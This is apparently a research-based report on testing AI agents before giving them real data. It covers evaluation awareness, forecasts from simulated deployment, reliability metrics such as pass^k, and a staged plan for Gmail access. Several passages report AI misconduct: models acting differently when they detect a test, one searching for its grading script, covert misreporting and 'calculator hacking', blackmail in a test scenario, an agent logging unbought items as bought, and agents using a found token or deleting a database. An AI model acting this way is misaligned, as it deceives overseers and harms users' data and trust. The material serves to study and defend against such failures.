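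Petersson's experience suggests the gap depends on how complicated the business is. Vending machines went well after about six months, while the café and a shop in San Francisco were still doing poorly. Even a simple job can get complicated when many requests arrive at once. When about 25 journalists at Fortune asked one of his agents to buy supplies for a conference, it lost track of orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference.

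Some real situations would also be hard for a test designer to anticipate. One Anthropic employee asked the office shop for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Simulated customers can also change how an agent behaves. In a simulated run Petersson describes, Anthropic's model Fable considered refusing a refund for a defective item because the customer was not real and could not be harmed. This is an example of evaluation awareness, a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, its test results can be misleading even when the test environment is otherwise accurate.

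The most direct way to measure it is to ask. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would have hurt anyone in the real world. If v_k is 1 when the answer to question k points to a test and 0 when it points to real use, the score for a record over K questions is

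P(eval) = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_K) / K.

The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for one that separates the two perfectly. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models.

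Models may recognise tests partly through clues unrelated to testing. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that every model rated real sessions as more lifelike when a Claude model had written the replies. The average P(eval) was 0.41 for real sessions with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 and about 0.60 for those with replies by Gemini. A benchmark that takes its real sessions from one family of models and its tests from another could therefore overstate how well a model recognises tests.

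Asking a model whether it is being tested also suggests to it that it might be. The researchers therefore treat their result as an upper bound on how often models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. They assume that models answer honestly, which nobody has yet checked.

A second method is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This gives a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos behaved as if aware of a test without any sign of this in its reasoning, and puts the rate of such remarks at 10–15% in audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 1–3% in earlier models. The rate also depends heavily on the test. The evaluation company Apollo Research found such remarks in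 up to a third of the runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed, compared with 1–3% in the audits of models before Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can check them for signs that the model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models, and it separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six. A detectable pattern may not affect the model's decisions, so researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the model's behavior changes too.

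### Conduct when a model believes the situation is real

Apollo Research and OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind in 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers, describes a training run in which awareness of tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it. To find out whether reasoning about tests affected behaviour, the researchers removed passages about being tested from an OpenAI model's reasoning and let it continue. Covert behaviour, such as misreporting what it had done, became more common after this change and less common when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none.

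The effect was clear but incomplete. Hobbhahn suggests that the models were weighing several considerations at once, or that deleting the visible words didn't stop them from recognizing the tests. He also describes Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more after researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content.

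*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, describes a 2026 result from a test scenario in which a model had an opportunity to commit blackmail. The model's output mentioned being in a test in 71% of runs, and it never committed blackmail. After researchers suppressed 28 internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness, its output mentioned a test in 3% of runs, and it committed blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%. Altering a model's internals can change its behaviour for unrelated reasons, so the rate in a real office may not be 7%. But the original rate of zero clearly gave too favourable a picture of what the model could do.

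Other studies found weaker effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added and removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of downloadable models and found at most a small effect on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a loose connection between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, though its detailed behavioural analysis covered a single model. However, Bharadwaj summarises research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that found that stated awareness of being tested made downloadable models appear safer than they were.

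The studies may disagree partly because their methods differed. Editing a model's reasoning changes what it has written, while suppressing internal patterns may change whether it recognizes the test. The studies also used different models and tasks. A long task with tools gives a model more opportunity to act on a belief that nobody will be hurt than a written question does.

Recognizing a test can make an agent look either better or worse than it would in real use. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, named after the idea that people behave differently when observed, warns that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it believes there are no real consequences. The case in which Fable considered withholding a refund fits this pattern.

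### Good conduct in an obvious test

When recognition improves conduct, it reduces how much a clean test can prove. Let f be the failure rate when the model believes a situation is real, d the share of test runs it recognises as tests, and g the probability that recognition prevents a failure that would otherwise have happened. The failure rate in the test is then

(1 − d × g) × f.

Suppose an agent fails in 10% of real runs and recognises 99% of test runs as tests. If it never fails when it recognises a test, its test failure rate is 0.1%, and there is a 74% chance that 300 test runs will produce no failures. The rule of three would then put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1%, a tenth of the true rate. But if recognition prevents only half of the failures, the test failure rate is about 5%, and 300 runs are practically certain to include at least one failure.

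How misleading a test is therefore depends on how consistently a model changes its behaviour when it recognises the test. In the Apollo and OpenAI experiment, the effect was partial, which suggests that ordinary tests may understate some failures without hiding them completely. In the blackmail experiment, the original model never failed, so repeating the same obvious test might not have exposed the problem.

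*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the tests. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to check whether models recognise tests. Apollo sells such evaluations and would benefit from the access, but the experiments with suppressed patterns support its argument.

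A model might easily recognise an inbox full of invented newsletters as a test. There is no sign in Yue's account that her agent did, and compaction alone could explain the deletions. But she would have had little chance of noticing, since a model that behaved well because it recognised a test would have looked just like a reliable one.

### Tests built from real usage

OpenAI has tried to make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. They then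 tested the forecast by running the same graders on the released model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

The method largely removed the signs of a test. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2 both as the model tested and to classify its sessions.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
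|---|---|---|
| Sessions the model classified as tests when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Reasoning that mentioned an alignment test (alignment tests only) | 1.20–26.8% | 0.018% |

In the simulated conversations, each rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations. So the 99% in the worked example above is realistic for traditional tests, at least when a model is asked directly.

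When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one release to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. An older test made from prompts that had previously caused trouble was right 54% of the time on the same kinds of misbehaviour. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this doesn't rule out large errors, because forecasts that were all ten times too low would have a correlation of 1. On average, forecasts differed from real rates by a factor of about 1.75.

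Overall, the simulation did about as well as a forecast that assumed nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Many of the rates had hardly changed since GPT-5.2, so the simulation had little to predict. It did better than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half.

The simulation's largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the software in the simulation and in the live product. They estimate that an exact copy of the live software would have reduced the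 worst error to about 2.5-fold. The simulation used real prompts, so realistic prompts alone were not enough to make it accurate.

This problem is harder for agents, because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's programming agent, Codex. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. Without these aids, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from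 guessing.

Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that realistic details make a test more convincing, but help less when the task itself is implausible. It gave the AI system that runs its tests real system prompts, tools and code. In scenarios that tempted the model to cheat on programming tasks, the share of comparisons in which a judge mistook the test for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. In high-stakes or far-fetched scenarios, the task was still the main sign of a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario.

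In real use, a radio station run by Gemini played a song associated with Nazi marches after a listener asked for it. To find out how often this would happen, Andon Labs copied the station's entire history up to that point and replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. For those two, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 11%. Petersson reports that agents in such copies seemed much less aware that they were in a simulation, particularly in the first few turns.

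Outside researchers rarely have private conversations or a company's history to copy. When Williams and colleagues replaced their own data with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts still identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Public data therefore makes independent checks of chatbots more feasible, but WildChat contains no sessions of agents working in someone's mailbox.

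### From a test score to an expectation

Predicting real-world performance from a test score requires knowing how far earlier scores were from real results. The gap METR found isn't a general conversion rate, because it concerns one attempt at a patch and its size varied between projects. The web and shop comparisons changed too many things at once to give any rate. OpenAI's forecasts come closest to providing one, because the researchers could compare predicted and actual rates across several releases.

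Even the average forecast error can change a decision. The agent in the earlier example saves 15 minutes a session and loses 200 hours in a failure, so it is worth using only if it fails less than once in 800 sessions. A forecast of one failure in 1,000 sessions would seem to justify using it. If the real rate is 1.75 times the forecast, the agent fails about once in 570 sessions and loses more time than it saves. With an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, it would fail about once in 48.

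Those error factors come from chat conversations with successive models from one company, whose users changed little between releases. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same accuracy after a large change in what a model can do. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would also probably not appear in a million simulated ones.

A comparison between two agents is easier to carry over from a test to real use than a failure rate, because errors that affect both agents equally cancel out. The comparison may help a user choose between the agents, but it doesn't establish whether either is safe enough to connect to a real inbox. Someone who has run an agent only on a toy inbox has no earlier forecast to compare with real results, so they can't tell whether to multiply the trial's failure rate by two or by twenty.

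## Repeated runs: how consistent agents are

An agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, even with the same task and test environment. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses tokens. Some variation remains at a temperature of zero, because rounding in the arithmetic can vary slightly with how busy the server is. One different token early in a run can lead the agent to open another file or choose another tool, and its later steps depend on the result.

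A single success is therefore weak evidence about the next attempt. An agent that succeeds at a task 95% of the time is only about twice as likely to succeed on the first try as one that succeeds 50% of the time, but about 170 times as likely to succeed eight times in a row.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

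pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

| Success rate per run | At least one success in eight runs (pass@8) | Eight successes in eight runs (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 92% |

Pass@k is the relevant measure when someone can discard the failures. A programmer with eight versions of a patch and a good set of tests needs only one version that works. An inbox owner cannot discard a session in which the agent deleted mail. If an agent waits for approval in 90% of sessions, it has a 43% chance of waiting in all of the first eight.

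*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k. In this benchmark, an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline while a second model plays the customer. A program then compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded at fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. *CAST* (2026) still uses the measure, applying it to τ-bench and to a harder version whose simulated customers behave in more varied ways.

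To estimate pass^k, testers run each task several times and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes. They then average this share over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 60%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. Suppose both succeed in 90% of runs across ten tasks. If the first succeeds 90% of the time at every task, its pass^8 is 43%. If the second always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%, and its user can learn to do the tenth task by hand.

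### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured such differences in 15 models. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. Robustness means continuing to work when conditions change. Predictability means giving a useful indication of when the agent is likely to be wrong. Safety, which they define narrowly, means limiting how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results. They divide these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

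| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that differ between two runs' sequences |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
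| Robustness | Faults, data formats and wording (three metrics) | Accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC: how often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)² |
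| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, weighted 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high) |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

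OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was GAIA, 165 questions that agents answer by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The other was the airline part of τ-bench. The researchers kept 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it.

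For the robustness tests, GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, with typing errors and abbreviations, to imitate hurried users. The researchers also made tool calls fail at random and changed the format of dates, field names and other data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for broken rules, such as cancelling a booking without the customer asking.

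### How to read an outcome consistency score

The variance of a task's result is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency is 1 minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)².

At p = 0.9 this is 0.8², or 0.64. At p = 0.5 it is 0, because knowing the task then doesn't help predict the next run. At p = 0.1 it is 0.64 again, because an agent that nearly always fails is as consistent as one that nearly always succeeds. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, agents with accuracies of 12.9% and 79.2% both score 0.84 for consistency.

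An early version of the study calculated outcome consistency incorrectly. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the first formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all have the same outcome. Under the corrected formula, an agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36 on that task. The first version's outcome consistency figures, which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan summarised for general readers in *New Paper*, are therefore too low.

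The corrected score describes the five runs accurately but is a little too high as a forecast. Five runs cannot split evenly between success and failure, and they sometimes agree by luck, so a task with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. The formula (5S − 1)/4, where S is the average score from five runs, removes this bias.

The corrected figure also gives the probability that a success will repeat. The chance that two runs of a task both succeed is p². Since (2p − 1)² equals 4p² − 4p + 1, the average of p² over all tasks is

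(C + 4A − 1)/4,

where C is the corrected consistency and A is the accuracy. Dividing by A gives the chance that a run succeeds when another run of the same task has succeeded.

The last row of the next table applies this to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in December 2025 and April 2026. The other figures come from Princeton's GAIA page, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

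| | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Chance that a success repeats | 60% | 80% | 89% | 93% |

One success is limited evidence that an agent will succeed again. After seeing GPT-5.5 answer a GAIA question correctly, a user should raise their estimate of its chance of success on that question from 63% to 80%. The next attempt still has a one-in-five chance of failing, even with the same wording and tools.

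### Accuracy and reliability over time

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The least accurate of the 15 agents averaged 16.7% accuracy over the two benchmarks and scored 0.69 for overall reliability, while the most accurate averaged 80.0% and scored 0.85. The researchers found that over two years of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's limited set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier.

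The contrast between the gains in accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the scores work. Robustness was already above 0.8 for every agent, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, average accuracy rose from 46.7% to 71.1% and reliability from 0.76 to 0.84. The error rate therefore fell by almost half and the gap to a perfect reliability score by a third, a smaller difference than the raw numbers suggest.

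An agent that fails a task every time also scores as high on outcome consistency as one that succeeds every time. GPT-5.5's consistency score on GAIA was only 0.02 higher than GPT-5.2's, but the chance that a success would repeat rose by 20 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had earned much of its score by failing the same questions every time. For users who want a task done correctly each time, recent models have improved more than the consistency scores indicate.

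Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. Agents used similar types of action from run to run but in different orders. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in the types of action and 0.53 for consistency in their order. Differences in order matter to an auditor who has to follow what the agent did, but less to someone who only wants the right messages filed.

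Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026) reports that agents' failures are mostly consistent across runs. It covers more than 75,000 runs by 18 models on about 1,000 private business tasks, or roughly four runs per model on each task. The best model reliably finished about half of the tasks and tended to fail the same ones each time. Toloka is promoting its own benchmark, and outsiders cannot examine the private tasks. If the result is right, a tester with time for 100 runs would find more failures by trying 100 different tasks once than by trying 20 tasks five times, although repeated runs are still needed to find intermittent failures.

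### Reworded requests and failing tools

Rewording a request still changed the results for many models. Robustness to rewording on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77, so its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53% when the requests were reworded to sound like hurried users. GPT-5.5 lost almost a tenth of its accuracy on GAIA and none on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less damage on τ-bench because the agent has few valid actions, whereas on GAIA it can start a different web search.

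Some of the loss may come from the rewritten requests. GPT-4o was supposed to preserve the meaning exactly, but in one published example it changed "the most recent census data" to "recent census data". The automatic filter removed formatting errors and very short versions, and would not have caught a change like this. An agent that answered the altered question correctly could have received a lower score.

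Agents coped much better with failing tools, and most scored close to 1, but the test was milder than it appears. The software made 20% of calls fail, then, according to the published code, retried each failed call up to three times. The first retry had a 30% chance of succeeding, the second 50% and the third 70%. All three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would have seen errors on only about 2% of calls. This may help explain why Zhou and colleagues found a much larger drop when the first call in each task failed, although they tested mostly small models.

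### Confidence and rule violations

Recent models' confidence ratings match their average success rate more closely than older models' ratings did, but many still don't separate right answers from wrong ones. On GAIA, the most accurate agent's ratings had an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. Their Brier score was 0.80, and the agent would have scored better (0.84) by reporting 79% confidence for every answer, even though that would not help anyone find the errors. The agents also gave their ratings only after finishing, so a low rating can prompt someone to check an answer but can't prevent a deletion the agent has already made.

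Rule violations were much rarer in newer models. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the share of tasks without a violation ranged from 67% for the least accurate agent to 99% for the most accurate. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds.

Serious violations still occurred. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench tasks, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.2, a difference of only a violation or two. GPT-5.5's harm severity score was 0.40, so its violations had an average weight of 0.6. Since a medium violation counts for 0.5, at least a fifth of its violations were high severity, which means they occurred in more than 1% of its tasks. That estimate depends on a handful of cases and on GPT-4o's judgment of their severity.

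Rabanser and colleagues argue in hindsight that metrics like these could have exposed the weakness in Replit's agent before it deleted Lemkin's database, but they did not test that agent. Testers can also score a severe failure only if it occurs during the test, and five runs of each task will miss most of the rare ones.

### Limits of the study and two objections

The study covers only two kinds of work, and with just 26 airline tasks, each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective and that they relied on a language model to judge safety. Running the agents at a temperature of zero may also have made them look more consistent than they would be in a product that uses a higher temperature. The results include Claude Opus 4.7 but not Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models may do better.

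Each benchmark also used a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. Switching only the scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points on one set of questions. A user running the same model in OpenClaw therefore cannot assume the Princeton scores apply.

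Mistakes in a test setup can also produce misleading consistency. While auditing their GAIA scaffold, the Princeton team found that a missing component had made agents fail every task involving a particular type of spreadsheet, and failing every time counts as perfect consistency. They also found that agents could reach the correct answers in a file stored with the task or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. They fixed these problems for the final version.

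One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that is always right. It also holds approximately for models that come close, because an agent with accuracy A must have an average pass^k of at least 1 − k(1 − A). At 99% accuracy, pass^8 is at least 92%, however the errors are distributed. At 80% accuracy, about the best in the study, the formula's minimum is negative and therefore uninformative. The researchers also expect benchmarks to get harder as models improve, which would keep accuracy well below 100%. High accuracy on one wording of a task also does not guarantee high accuracy on another.

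A second objection is that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks an agent for ideas wants different ones each time, and an agent that can vary its approach may find a way around an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out the metrics that do not suit their purpose. In Yue's task, it mattered whether the agent waited for approval, but not in what order it read the messages.

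### Short runs with nothing at stake

The researchers stopped each GAIA run after ten minutes and each τ-bench run after five. Each run also began as a new session, so an agent could follow a rule in all five runs and still lose it when its context is compacted in most long sessions. Pass^k has the same limitation because it multiplies the success rate of fresh sessions and has no term for session length.

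Rabanser and colleagues leave long sessions to future research, although one of their examples shows why such sessions matter. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile or declared its love for users during extended conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. The researchers say that consistency metrics would capture this kind of instability, but they would do so only if testers let the repeated conversations run long enough for it to appear.

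τ-bench's rule against cancelling or changing a booking without the customer's agreement resembles Yue's rule about approval. But the customer is another language model and the bookings are fictional, so a model that detects this may behave differently with a real customer. The study also deliberately excludes attacks such as prompt injection.

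## What testing would justify access to real data

Benchmark runs are short and put nothing at risk, so a good score doesn't show whether an agent should get access to real data. Companies that run agents face this decision regularly, and many rely less on testing than on limiting what the agent can do.

### How companies test agents now

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in regular use or in a pilot. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known answers. These teams compared versions of the agent on live users, collected feedback and monitored the agent in use. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% had people check the output, 52% used a language model to judge it and 42% used fixed rules.

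Some of these teams would struggle to build a benchmark. One agent prepares requests for insurance approval, and its developers learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or somebody loses money.

Later surveys of companies that build AI products found similar practices. *AlphaEval* (2026) covers 27 companies linked to a startup accelerator. Three had a structured set of test cases that ran automatically, and another three relied entirely on users' feedback after release. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), twelve practitioners described "vibe checks", which are informal trials of a system. Testing an agent on a toy inbox for a few weeks is also a vibe check.

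Pan and colleagues found that teams make up for weak testing by restricting the agent. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. One team's agent investigates server faults and writes bug reports for engineers, but has only read access to the servers. Other teams let the agent make changes in an isolated copy, where rule-based checks examine them before they go live. Several released the agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and experts are close by.

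The study cannot show that these restrictions made the agents succeed, because it left out agents that never reached a pilot. It also drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks and dates from 2025. Still, Yue's weeks of testing on a toy inbox may be as much testing as some of these teams do, and her agent then had far more freedom than most of theirs.

### What official guidance covers

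Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend trying agents in an isolated environment, giving them the fewest permissions the task allows, and extending their access in phases. One of their examples of excessive permission is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also recommend that a person approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records, and that the operator, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

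The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out most real inboxes, which contain medical letters, contracts and password reset links.

The guidance does not specify how many test runs an agent needs or what score it must reach. The agencies consider current evaluation methods so immature that it is nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security.

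*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, introduces a January 2026 draft for organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems. NIST acknowledges there that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim. In a comment on the draft, Princeton University researchers urged NIST to cover reliability as well as capability. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft from August, sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left agents out of its best-practice document because they raise further questions, such as how to set up the isolated environment.

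An inbox owner can therefore find official support for extending access in stages, but has to work out the numbers.

### Permissions in Gmail

When a user connects a program to Gmail, Google gives the program an access token with one or more scopes, each of which permits certain actions. Nylas, which sells software for connecting programs to email, explains that the mail provider rejects any request outside those scopes. Because the provider enforces this limit, compaction cannot weaken it.

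These are the scopes in Google's documentation that matter most for an agent that sorts mail.

| Scope | What the agent can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the text of messages | It judges messages by sender and subject alone |
| gmail.readonly | Read messages and settings | It passes on what it reads through another tool |
| gmail.modify | Read, write, send and trash mail, but not bypass the trash | It trashes mail in bulk or sends messages |
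| gmail.settings.basic | Change settings and filters | A filter keeps misfiling new mail |
| mail.google.com | Read, write, send and permanently delete mail | Mail disappears for good |

Google advises developers to request the last scope only if their program has to delete mail without first moving it to the trash. Muhammad, an engineer at Nylas, describes a Gmail command that requires this scope and permanently deletes up to 1,000 messages in one request. The messages skip the trash, where a user could have recovered them for 30 days.

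People can grant this scope without meaning to. Google's *Restricted Scopes* counts any use of IMAP, POP3 or SMTP, the standard protocols for mail programs, as use of the full scope. Someone who connects an agent through IMAP therefore gives it the broadest access.

Yue's agent was moving mail to the trash, which the gmail.modify scope allows. Only a narrower scope, such as read-only access, would have prevented that. The trash protects the owner only if they notice a mistake within 30 days. An agent that archives a message, or labels it "proposed for deletion", gives the owner as long as they need to notice.

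Every scope in Google's list that lets a program file and trash mail also lets it send mail. An owner who wants an agent to file and trash mail but not send it needs a small program between the agent and Gmail, like the intermediate software that one team in Pan and colleagues' study uses to hide production systems from its agent. This gateway holds the Gmail token and offers the agent a few commands, such as listing, reading and trashing. It can block the agent from trashing more than 20 messages in a session and hold each request until the owner approves it. The approval rule then no longer depends on the model's memory, though an owner who approves requests out of habit can still defeat it.

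The agent must not be able to read the token or edit the gateway. PocketOS's agent found a token in its surroundings and used it, and an agent that can run commands on the same computer as the gateway might do the same. Running the gateway on a separate computer or under a separate user account would prevent this.

Read-only permissions do little to prevent disclosure. An agent with read-only access to mail and open access to the web could still send private text elsewhere after a prompt injection. Preventing that requires restricting the agent's other tools too.

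### A staged plan for an inbox

Restricting an agent also reduces the testing it needs. Suppose an agent saves its owner 15 minutes each session and can trash at most 20 messages each session, and each message takes the owner a minute to restore. The owner then spends at most 20 minutes restoring messages after a failed session. If tests have put the failure rate below 5%, the expected restoration time is less than a minute a session.

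Ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 59 sessions without a failure. The agent in the earlier example, which wastes 200 hours each time it fails, would need about 2,400.

The plan below is for the restricted agent. Its order follows the six agencies' advice on phased access. The sample sizes come from the formula for clean runs and the costs just described, so an owner with different costs would need different sample sizes. "Failure" means any outcome on the list from stage 1.

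| Stage | What it can detect | Sample | Pass mark | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the outcomes that must not happen | Permissions the task does not need | 300 messages chosen at random from the real inbox | A permission blocks each irreversible outcome, and a log would record the others | Do not connect the agent if an irreversible outcome remains possible |
| 2. Run the agent on an isolated, full-size copy | Failures due to volume, variety and long sessions | 30 sessions | No failures (rate below 9.5%) | Stop at the first failure, fix the cause and restart; at most two restarts |
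| 3. Provoke failures on the copy | Lost rules, misread wording, ignored stop commands | 59 sessions | No failures (rate below 5%) | Same as stage 2 |
| 4. Shadow mode on live mail | Poor judgement about current mail | 300 proposed deletions over at least two weeks | No message the owner needs (rate below 1%) | Return to stage 2 if the agent proposes deleting one |
| 5. Reversible actions with a cap | Faults that appear when commands take effect on live mail | 30 sessions, at most 20 messages each | No unapproved actions, and a successful test of restoring mail | Return to read-only access after one unapproved action |
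| 6. Wider access | Faults in new versions or with new kinds of mail | 30 clean sessions before each increase; stage 3 again after any change | No unapproved actions | Return to read-only access after one unapproved action |

For an inbox, the list in stage 1 might include trashing a message without approval, deleting one permanently, sending anything, creating a filter, and continuing after an order to stop. Writing the list first can change which agent an owner chooses. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes a test of ten models on public-service work, meant to be run before an agent touches live records. In its example, an institution chose one of the models that finished the fewest files, because none of its files contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate.

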